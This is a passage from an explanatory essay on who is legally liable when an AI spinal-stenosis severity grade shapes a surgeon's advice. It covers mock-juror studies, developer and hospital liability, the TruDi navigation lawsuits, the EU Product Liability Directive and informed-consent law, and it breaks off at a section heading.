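| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Every group rated the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose as least reasonable, as the 2019 analysis would predict. But under that analysis, a doctor is also liable for accepting unusual advice and safe for rejecting it. Americans in 2020 rated accepting unusual advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in 2023 they rated the two choices about equally. These participants seemed to treat the AI's recommendation as a partial excuse for departing from standard care.

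The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the researchers excluded nearly half of the 2023 American sample, mostly for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, so the 2020 and 2023 samples may not be comparable. Another 1,358 adults, from the German general public, deferred to the AI somewhat less than the Americans did.

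Research on radiologists shows a clearer penalty for disagreeing with software. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues presented 1,334 adults with mock malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed the problem too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all.

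According to 2 Minute Medicine, participants were less likely to side with the patient if they learned the AI's false discovery rate (the share of its alarms that are wrong) or its false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong). A surgeon who had rejected a "severe" grade could use the same kind of evidence, but only if somebody had measured the software's accuracy on similar patients.

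Mock jurors were also less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan twice. In a later experiment by the same research team, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions.

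*Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Khullar et al., 2021) found that, when asked about medical AI errors in general, 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians thought the physician should be responsible. Only 32.9% of the public would hold the software's vendor liable, compared with 43.8% of physicians.

### What jurors say and what the law requires

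Participants in these studies read a short story and gave their own opinions, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides, receives instructions on the law from a judge, and has to agree on a verdict. Tobia and colleagues measured how reasonable a decision seemed, which is not the same as finding someone liable, and nearly all average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. Courts also judge doctors by what they should have done with the information available at the time, but participants in the radiology studies knew that the bleed or cancer was there, which makes missing it look more careless than it may have been.

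The surveys still matter in the United States, because lawyers settle claims based on what they expect a jury to do. They matter much less in England, where no jury will hear the case.

None of the experiments involved a decision to operate, but together they suggest that an American jury might be harder on the surgeon in version B than on the one in version A, who acted in line with the software. The surgeon in version B rejected a grade of "severe", and the patient then lost strength in a foot. To a layperson, that surgeon may seem like the radiologist who ignored the AI's warning. If surgeons believe that juries think this way, a doubtful "severe" grade gives them a legal reason to recommend surgery. This could lead to unnecessary operations, which are more serious than the unnecessary scans a radiologist may order after a false alarm.

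The surgeon in version B had one advantage over the radiologists in the experiments. A qualified specialist had read the same scan and written "moderate", so the surgeon was choosing between two readings.

### Risk in both directions

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims in the UK, warns that a doctor who rejects a sound AI output may face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows a bad output may become the "liability sink", the person held legally liable although others contributed to the harm (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). The organisation has an interest in the matter because it helps pay for its members' defence.

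This bind is less severe in law than it sounds. A surgeon who takes a proper history, examines the patient and chooses an accepted treatment has a good defence in both versions. But a lawsuit can be long and distressing even when the doctor wins, and nobody can yet say how a court will treat a rejected grade. In November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants vendors to be liable for defective products. Such laws would make rejecting a grade safer for the surgeon, but they could also make it harder for a patient to recover compensation when the surgeon ignored a correct grade without good reason.

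Uncertainty about the law may change what doctors do. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended drugs and doses, and interviewed them about using it as the senior doctor at a large hospital. The physicians spoke of responsibility for their colleagues, hospital and profession as well as their patients. They also said that doubts about their legal liability would lead them to avoid using the tool's output.

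Nineteen interviews about a hypothetical tool cannot show how common this attitude is, or whether the physicians would really avoid the tool. Spine surgery also differs from prescribing a drug because a surgeon can't put back the bone removed in a decompression, while a doctor can often change a dose the next day. A surgeon may also find it harder to avoid a grade than a drug recommendation, because the hospital's software may add the grade to the scan report automatically. If the case goes wrong, a patient's lawyer can then use the report to show that the grade was available.

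### What a written record can do

Since the grade will probably stay in the patient's file, the surgeon's best protection is a note explaining what they made of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports and supports Sokol's recommendation that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the software produced it, and that they write the justification down. "Operated because AI grade severe" gives no such grounds. An adequate note would be "Pain on walking, relieved by bending forward, no improvement after four months of physiotherapy, patient wants surgery", which would support the operation even if the canal turned out to be only moderately narrow.

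For version B, the note should record the normal strength and reflexes, both readings of the scan, the reason for waiting and the follow-up plan. An expert could use that note to defend the advice as a plan for careful monitoring, but without it the jury might see only that the grade was severe and the surgeon did nothing.

The surgeon should also record the software's name and version, since an update can change the grade that the same scan receives. If the radiologist reread the scan after seeing the disagreement, the file should show that too. The mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, but a real jury can take a second reading into account only if it knows about it.

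Records can also help the patient's case. Basile and colleagues point out that AI recommendations in the file that nobody acted on in time may make the doctor's failure plain. A note that the surgeon wrote before opening the grade may do the same if the final recommendation differs from it. The change is awkward for a surgeon who cannot explain it, but one who asked the radiologist about the disagreement and re-examined the patient after seeing the grade can cite those steps as the reason.

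## When are the developer and the hospital liable?

A surgeon who took a careful history and kept a good note may win the case even if the software's grade was wrong. The patient in version A would then get compensation only if a claim succeeded against the company that made the software or the hospital that installed it. Patients' lawyers often sue everyone involved, because they cannot tell at the start whose mistake mattered and because each defendant is likely to blame the others.

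### Claims against the developer

*Dissecting Tort Liability for AI-Driven Technologies in Surgery*, Maastricht University's summary of a talk by the law professor Mindy Duffourc, distinguishes two kinds of liability. A company pays under fault-based liability if it behaved unreasonably, and under strict product liability if its product was defective, however careful the company was.

A patient in the United States could claim that the design was defective, but many American courts require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Duffourc asks whether a medical AI system is defective just because it is not 100% accurate, and under this test it isn't. Trained physicians in the Hofstra experiment missed the reference grade on almost two levels in five, so software that is sometimes wrong could still be better than the readers it assists. The patient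 has to identify a better design that the developer could have sold. In the invented case, the best candidate is probably software that returns "moderate or severe" for a borderline scan, as the Zurich researchers' version of SpineNet did. The developer could reply that nobody has shown that surgeons make better decisions with vaguer grades.

The patient could also claim that the developer failed to warn users of a known limit. For example, Hashimoto and colleagues say that a developer must state explicitly if its software has not been validated for certain patients. This claim is often easier to make than one for defective design, because adding a sentence to the manual costs almost nothing. The FDA's summary for Remedy Logic's product reports larger errors in patients over 51. A company with such a result is in a much better position if it also put the result where users would see it.

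Finally, the patient could claim that the developer was negligent in training or testing the software. If the patient is 68, their lawyer would want to know how many older people were in the test set and how the company responded to the results. That information is in the company's files, so the claim depends on a court ordering the company to hand it over.

### Is a severity grade a product?

Strict product liability developed around physical goods, and American states differ on what else counts as a product. *The New Frontier* (Sexton, 2024) discusses whether state product liability statutes cover AI-enabled medical devices.

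Courts have recently been more willing to treat software as a product. In 2022, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not any ideas it expressed (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). The court made the same distinction, allowing claims about defects in the app but not about "ideas or expressions within the app" (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

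The word "severe" could fall on either side of that line, because it is both a program's output and a statement about a patient. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) suggests how a court might decide. Two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it compared to a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. A surgeon uses a grade much as a pilot uses a chart, for a technical result. The patient would therefore have a good argument that the grade is a product, particularly as the FDA already regulates such software as a medical device.

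If the court disagreed, the patient could still sue the developer for negligence, which does not require a product.

### When a warning to the doctor is enough

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. The doctor then decides what the patient needs to know. A federal appeals court gave the rule its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that damaged a patient's retinas. The company lost because it had not adequately warned the doctors.

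The rule would therefore protect a developer only if it told surgeons about the software's limits. If it didn't, the patient must still show that a proper warning would have changed the surgeon's decision. The claim may fail if the surgeon testifies that they would have operated anyway.

The learned intermediary rule assumes that a doctor chooses a product after reading about it, as when prescribing a drug. But a hospital committee buys grading software, an IT department installs it, and the surgeon sees the grade on the scan report. The developer may have sent its warnings to people who never treat patients. A court could decide that warning the hospital was enough, or that the developer also had to show the warning to the surgeons who see the grade. The second view fits the reason for the rule better, because the rule depends on the doctor having read the warning.

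### Whether federal clearance blocks the claim

Federal law prevents states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a man's heart artery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, so the US Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empted (overrode) the patient's claims that the device was unsafe.

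Most devices enter the market by the easier 510(k) route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a failed pacemaker to proceed because finding a device equivalent to an older one does not impose a particular design. The three spinal products that the FDA cleared in 2024 all used the 510(k) route, so this defence would probably fail for them.

Patients therefore lose some of their right to sue only when the FDA has examined a device closely. This makes some sense, because lawsuits matter more when the earlier check was weaker. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) cites research linking 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of the FDA's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Reuters also reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left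 or lost their jobs in early 2025, although a government spokesperson said the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product.

### The surgeon's decision in between

The developer's strongest defence is that the surgeon's choice, not the software, caused the operation, because a grade cannot harm anyone until somebody acts on it. Courts do not accept this argument automatically. Someone else's later act usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, and a company that sells severity grades for patients with spinal problems can foresee that surgeons will use them.

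The patient still has to prove that the surgeon would not have operated without the wrong grade, and the surgeon is the main witness. A surgeon who is also a defendant has a reason to say the history and examination justified the operation and the grade made little difference, which also helps the developer. If the surgeon says the grade was decisive, the claim against the developer becomes stronger, but the surgeon has admitted relying on a measurement that the product's instructions required users to confirm. A note written before the surgeon saw the grade would be better evidence than either account.

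Contracts can strengthen the developer's defence, as the licence did in the Alabama case about a heart-screening tool. If other courts follow that decision, almost any developer could protect itself with one sentence leaving final medical decisions to doctors. That would be a poor rule for a grading tool whose cutoff was wrong from the start, because the authority to reject a grade does not help the surgeon see that the cutoff is wrong.

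In version B, the developer faces little risk of liability. The surgeon rejected the software's grade, so if the grade was correct, the software worked as it should. The patient might argue that surgeons had learned to ignore the software because it graded so many canals as severe, but would need records of those earlier grades to support the claim.

### Claims against the hospital

For a long time, American hospitals could argue that they only provided a building where doctors worked. *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) did much to end that defence. An 18-year-old with a broken leg lost it after the hospital's emergency doctor put on a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because its nurses had not checked the patient's circulation often enough and because it had not required a consultation. In *Thompson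 v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed the duties that a hospital owes patients directly, including maintaining safe and adequate equipment, overseeing the people who practise medicine there, and adopting and enforcing adequate policies.

Hashimoto and colleagues apply similar duties to AI. A hospital should vet the software before adopting it, make sure it suits local patients, train the staff who use it, install updates, monitor its performance and withdraw it if it does badly. They warn that individual departments often buy technology on their own, so nobody in the hospital sees all the risks.

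A hospital that never tested the software on its own scans would find this difficult to explain, because a useful test takes little work. Suppose the developer claims that about 30% of the software's "severe" grades will be wrong in a clinic like this one. The hospital could ask two radiologists to reread 50 levels that the software had called severe, without showing them the grade. If the claim is true, they should disagree with the software on about 15 of the 50. Fewer than 1 in 300 such tests would produce 25 or more disagreements, so that many would be good evidence of a problem. The radiologists might be the ones who are wrong, but the hospital would at least have a reason to investigate.

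The hospital might reply that comparable hospitals don't run such tests either, which helps its defence but isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the federal appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A small rural hospital has a better excuse. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to oversee AI, and suggest that these hospitals work with specialty societies and larger health systems.

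A hospital can also be liable for its employees' negligence, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. In England, a patient treated by the National Health Service normally sues the NHS trust, not the surgeon. In the United States, many surgeons are independent contractors, so the hospital is not usually liable for their mistakes, although many states make an exception if the patient reasonably believed that the surgeon worked for the hospital. These rules do not make the hospital liable for the software as if it were an employee. The patient must show that a person or organisation was careless, such as a radiologist who skipped a required check or a manager who ignored complaints.

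Most American courts treat hospitals as providers of a service rather than sellers of the equipment they use, so strict product liability seldom applies to them. A hospital that built its own grading software would be more exposed to liability, because it would also have the developer's duties.

### How a contract can move the cost

Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses when they supply AI to hospitals. A disclaimer limits what the developer owes the hospital if the software fails. An indemnity clause requires either the developer or the hospital to reimburse the other for claims that outsiders bring, usually on terms that favor the stronger negotiator.

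Suppose a jury awards the patient in version A $1,000,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the surgeon. Suppose also that the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer for patients' claims, and that state law makes each defendant pay only its own share.

| | Share set by the jury | Final cost with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500,000 | $0 |
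| Hospital | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Surgeon | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The patient never signed the contract, so the clause does not reduce the award. But the developer, which the jury found most at fault, pays nothing and has less financial reason to fix the software. A hospital that must pay the developer's share would want the developer to win, and might be less eager to look for records of earlier software failures.

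Courts read such indemnity clauses narrowly. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction Co.* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a party that wants indemnity for its own negligence must say so in specific terms. A hospital's insurance may also exclude liabilities the hospital took on by contract, so its lawyers have good reason to read the software agreement before anyone installs the product.

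### A failure at every layer

Hashimoto and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research to show how risks from the system, the clinician and the institution combine. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Their example is a bile duct injury involving two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon.

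Version A could happen in the same way if the canal was really only moderately narrow:

| Layer | What went wrong | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: training | Few training scans came from the type of scanner this hospital uses, so the software grades its scans too high | Defective design or negligence |
| Developer: warning | Its own tests showed the problem, but the manual did not mention it | Failure to warn |
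| Hospital: selection | It bought the software without trying it on its own scans | Negligent selection |
| Hospital: monitoring | Its radiologists had disagreed with many "severe" grades, but nobody collected the disagreements | Negligent oversight |
| Surgeon | Booked the operation without asking whether bending eased the pain or why the radiologist wrote "moderate" | Malpractice |

If any one of these safeguards had worked, the patient might have avoided the operation. Each failure can therefore be a cause of the harm, and a jury can hold all three defendants liable. The surgeon's mistake is not necessarily the largest just because it came last.

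The model can make several safeguards look more protective than they are. Suppose the hospital's checks miss one wrong grade in five and surgeons miss half of all wrong grades. If the two safeguards were independent, one wrong grade in ten would get past both. But the grades that get past the hospital are mostly wrong by only one category, and surgeons are likely to miss those too. If surgeons miss 90% of the wrong grades that reach them, nearly one wrong grade in five gets past both safeguards. In version A, the developer's silence also weakened the later safeguards, because neither the hospital nor the surgeon knew that this scanner needed extra care. That is a reason to assign the developer a larger share of the fault.

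### The TruDi lawsuits

No reported case appears to involve all of this for a severity grade. The closest ongoing litigation is about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not grade scans. In 2021, the medical device company Acclarent announced that the system would use machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects.

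Reuters reported in February 2026 on two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in which the same surgeon used TruDi. Erin Ralph sued in state court in Dallas over her June 2022 operation. She alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that he injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Donna Fernihough sued in federal court in Fort Worth, alleging a similar injury in May 2023. She also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations, including the surgeon's alleged warning.

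Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to the injuries. Acclarent's distribution argument could matter a great deal because Texas law protects many sellers that did not make the product, and a patient who sues the company whose brand is on the machine may be suing the wrong one.

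Reuters also counted reports to the FDA. In the roughly three years before TruDi had AI, the agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the following four years or so, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured. These figures cannot establish that the AI caused any of the problems, because the reports are unconfirmed, several can describe one incident, and the figures do not show how many more operations used TruDi in the later period. As the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat points out, a wrong position on the screen could also come from the tracking of the instruments or from the way someone set up the system.

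So far, the courts have mainly dealt with access to evidence. Before suing, Ralph asked for permission to question a representative of Acclarent about a possible product claim. A trial judge agreed, but in June 2024 the appeals court in Fort Worth ruled that he had abused his discretion and ordered Ralph to pay the costs (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). According to Law360's *Texas Court* (2024), even if her lawyer's statements at the hearing counted as evidence, they fell short of what Texas requires to allow such questioning before a lawsuit.

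Patients have a better chance once a suit is under way. On 21 September 2026, the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected a petition from Acclarent in a dispute over redacted documents, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The suit is probably Ralph's, because that court covers Dallas. The ruling concerned disclosure and did not find that Acclarent was at fault or that TruDi had injured anyone.

A patient suing over a spinal grade would have just as much trouble getting documents and more trouble proving causation, because a surgeon who receives a wrong grade may have weeks to examine the patient, call the radiologist and reconsider. If a navigation system shows an instrument in the wrong place, the injury can follow within seconds, while the surgeon is relying on the screen.

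The surgeon's ties to the manufacturer may also matter. Reuters reported that the surgeon in both TruDi operations received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Such payments are legal and common, and do not show that he did anything wrong. But the learned intermediary rule depends on the doctor's independent judgement, and a patient's lawyer could argue that a paid consultant is less independent.

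### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace one from 1985. Its definition of a product includes software and AI, while American courts are still deciding whether to treat them as products. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), patients can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product, and have more options if they cannot identify the manufacturer or it is outside the EU. A patient would therefore be less likely to lose the case by suing the wrong company.

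Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. Second, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes that it exists unless the company proves otherwise. Ralph's request in 2024 might have gone better under rules like these, although she would have needed to file a lawsuit first.

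The directive also does not let a company reduce what it owes the patient because someone else's act, such as the surgeon's, contributed to the harm. If a defective grade and a careless surgeon together caused the operation in version A, the patient could recover the full amount from the developer, which could then seek a contribution from the surgeon under national law. A contract cannot remove the patient's claim either. But the patient must still show that the grade influenced the decision, and the presumption helps only if that influence is already likely.

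Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. A patient injured in 2027 by software that a hospital bought in 2025 would generally fall under the older rules, unless a later update changed the software so much that it counts as a new product. The directive does not apply in England, where patients rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not mention software.

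The directive also does not help with claims that a hospital or surgeon was careless. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree on it. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer than a hospital that neglected to test the developer's software.

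### Proposals for dividing the liability

In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In November, the association called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. The association thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a product should be responsible for the resulting errors.

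There is a good argument for holding the developer and the hospital liable. Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, so it should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. The developer can test its software on thousands of scans, and the hospital can check it on 50. The surgeon sees one grade at a time and often has no way to tell that it is wrong. If the hospital adds the grade to every report, the surgeon did not choose to use it.

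However, the phrase "as intended" could make the protection narrower than doctors expect. A surgeon who acted on a grade from one of the cleared spinal products without anyone confirming the measurements would not have used the product as intended, and might lose the protection when the software had influenced the decision most.

Device makers oppose some of the duties that would come with a larger role. Their American trade association, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can also fairly argue that they cannot stop a surgeon from skipping the examination, and that a company that had to pay for every bad decision following a grade might withdraw useful software or price it beyond small hospitals. Hospitals generally want developers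 and vendors to monitor performance, arguing that flaws in an opaque system are hard for a hospital to find. Flaws in the system's inner workings are hard to find, but a hospital can compare the grades with its own radiologists' without understanding how the system works.

Patients have different reasons to object to a liability shield. A malpractice claim against a surgeon is expensive, but the surgeon usually has insurance, and the main evidence is in the patient's medical file. A product claim requires experts in software as well as surgery, and the TruDi cases show how long a patient may have to fight for documents. If the developer is a small company that has gone out of business, there may be nobody to pay compensation, so the association's demand for compulsory insurance matters to patients as well as doctors.

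Patients would be worst off if a law shielded doctors from liability and courts ruled as the one in Alabama did. The surgeon would avoid liability because the software was wrong, and the developer would avoid it because its licence left the decision to the surgeon. A legislature could prevent this by protecting the surgeon only when the patient can recover damages from the developer or the hospital.

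## What must the patient be told, and which part of the decision is the patient's?

The 68-year-old in version A agreed to the operation. After the bad result, the surgeon, the hospital or the developer may argue that the patient knew and accepted the risks. The strength of that argument depends on what the surgeon told the patient beforehand.

### Two tests for what a surgeon must say

Informed consent is agreement to a treatment by someone who knows what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. A surgeon who leaves out something important may be negligent even if the operation goes perfectly.

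Courts use two tests to decide what a surgeon must tell the patient. The reasonable-doctor test covers what competent colleagues would disclose, while the reasonable-patient test covers whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

The best-known American case for the reasonable-patient test is *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), in which a 19-year-old became paralysed after a decompression. His surgeon had not warned him of that risk. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose what the patient needs to know, rather than what the profession customarily discloses. This normally includes the risks, the alternatives and the likely result of having no treatment.

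*Health Law* (2014) counted 23 states and the District of Columbia that use a patient-based test. *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (Hall, 2024) also describes an almost even split. Hall, who helped draft the American Law Institute's summary of this law, thinks the two tests are converging because medical schools now teach doctors to focus on what patients want to know, though he admits this is partly a hope.

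The UK Supreme Court adopted a reasonable-patient test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, believing that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby suffered a serious injury. The court held that the *Bolam* test, which judges doctors by what a responsible body of doctors would accept, does not apply to advice about risks. Doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, as well as any that they know, or should know, this particular patient would care about. The court refused to set a percentage above which a risk matters, and it warned doctors against overwhelming patients with technical detail or relying on a signed form.

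Doctors keep more control over which alternatives they mention. The UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that a doctor must describe every alternative the doctor considers reasonable, including no treatment if that is reasonable. But the doctor may leave out a treatment they consider unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, even if other responsible doctors would offer it. In version B, an English surgeon would have to describe decompression if they thought it reasonable but second best, but might not have to if they thought it unreasonable. Because spine surgeons disagree so much, the options a patient hears about depend partly on which surgeon they see.

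When a doctor fails to mention a more aggressive treatment, as in version B, American courts seldom treat the omission as a question of consent. According to Hall, they usually ask whether it was ordinary negligence.

### Is the grade material?

Lawyers call information "material" if the surgeon has to disclose it. Consent law developed around risks and alternatives, whereas an AI grade is part of the surgeon's reason for recommending one treatment over another. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says American consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI use in most cases. One exception is when the patient asks directly.

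Under the reasonable-doctor test, a surgeon probably would not have to tell a patient, for now, that AI informed the decision. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that doctors rarely tell patients when AI has contributed materially to a finding on a scan.

Under the reasonable-patient test, whether the patient must be told about the software's grade depends on how it affected the advice. If the surgeon had already decided to recommend surgery and the radiologist agreed with the software, knowing about the grade would probably not have changed the patient's mind. If the surgeon had planned to wait but recommended surgery because the software graded the canal "severe", a reasonable patient would probably want to know that, especially if a radiologist had called the same canal "moderate".

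The disagreement would matter just as much if two radiologists had produced the readings. A surgeon who tells the patient "your scan shows severe narrowing" conceals the disagreement, whether or not the surgeon mentions AI.

To win compensation, a patient must prove more than that the surgeon should have disclosed the grade. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* also required proof that a prudent person in the patient's position would have refused the operation if properly informed. The draft that Hall describes also limits compensation to harms related to the missing information. If the canal was only moderately narrow, undergoing an operation the patient would otherwise have refused is a harm closely related to the disagreement over the grade. A wound infection after the same operation is harder to connect to that disagreement.

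### Should the surgeon mention the software anyway?

Hashimoto and colleagues think clinicians must tell patients when AI generates a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. They want the surgeon to explain what the AI does, how the surgeon checks and can override it, and what training the surgeon has had with it. They also warn that a patient might later challenge the consent as inadequate if nobody could explain how the software reached its recommendation. Chappell and Teven (2023) go further in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, saying that surgeons who use AI-assisted surgical robots should also admit that they do not know exactly how the software works.

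Disclosure also has a practical benefit, because a patient who knows that AI helped read the scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that others missed.

A severity grade is a claim about a particular patient's spine, so it resembles a radiologist's report, which surgeons normally discuss with patients. The usual objection to disclosing the grade is that surgeons do not disclose every tool they use. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. An AI developer interviewed for *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* said that patients don't need to know when a doctor has consulted a book or the internet. These comparisons do not fit a severity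 grade very well, because the choice of suture has no bearing on whether to operate and a textbook describes patients in general.

Hatherley (2025) makes a better objection in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He argues that if software is unreliable, hospitals should fix it, limit its role or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could reduce it. He also thinks it inconsistent to require a warning about the software's biases but not about the doctor's own. His objection is a good reason not to make patients consent to poor software. But even good software will sometimes disagree with a radiologist, and the patient can use that information.

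Disclosure can also make patients distrust useful software. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* cites evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' messages, but rated them significantly lower once they learned AI was involved. A patient might likewise dismiss a correct grade.

The commentary is mainly a critique of a framework by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu. Under the framework, a hospital should ask for consent if a tool is likely to cause physical harm and the patient could do something with the information. If only one of these is true, the hospital should notify the patient, and if neither is, it need do nothing. The risk counts as low if a human is likely to catch the tool's errors, but the commentary objects that automation bias makes this unreliable. The objection is convincing for severity grades, because surgeons are unlikely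 to notice a grade that is wrong by one category. A patient who knows about the disagreement can also ask for another reading, so a contested grade rates fairly high on both risk and the patient's ability to act. However, if the hospital's software grades every scan automatically, signing a separate consent form gives the patient no real choice, so it is more useful for the surgeon to explain the disagreement.

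### What patients say they want

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises surveys of American adults cited by Mello and her colleagues. In these, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Asked whether they would want to know about AI in their care, 63% said this was "very true". These answers concern AI in general, so they do not show how many people would decide differently about an operation.

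Interviews suggest that patients are more divided. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools were none of his concern. Another wanted to know that the opinion was the doctor's own but that AI had influenced it. A surgeon can satisfy both kinds of patient by mentioning the grade briefly and offering to say more.

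### Laws that require disclosure

Some recent laws require disclosure whether or not the information is material. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires doctors to tell a patient whenever they use AI in that patient's care. A transparency rule in the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers systems that interact directly with the patient, such as chatbots. It would not cover a grade that only the surgeon sees.

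The United States has no single disclosure rule. *The Informed Consent Frontier*, published by Censinet, which sells risk-management software, lists Texas SB 1188 and California AB 3030 as laws requiring disclosure. The Texas law covers AI that practitioners use for diagnosis, so it probably covers a severity grade. The California law covers messages that generative AI writes to patients, so it probably doesn't apply to a severity grade.

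### Why a grade cannot make the choice

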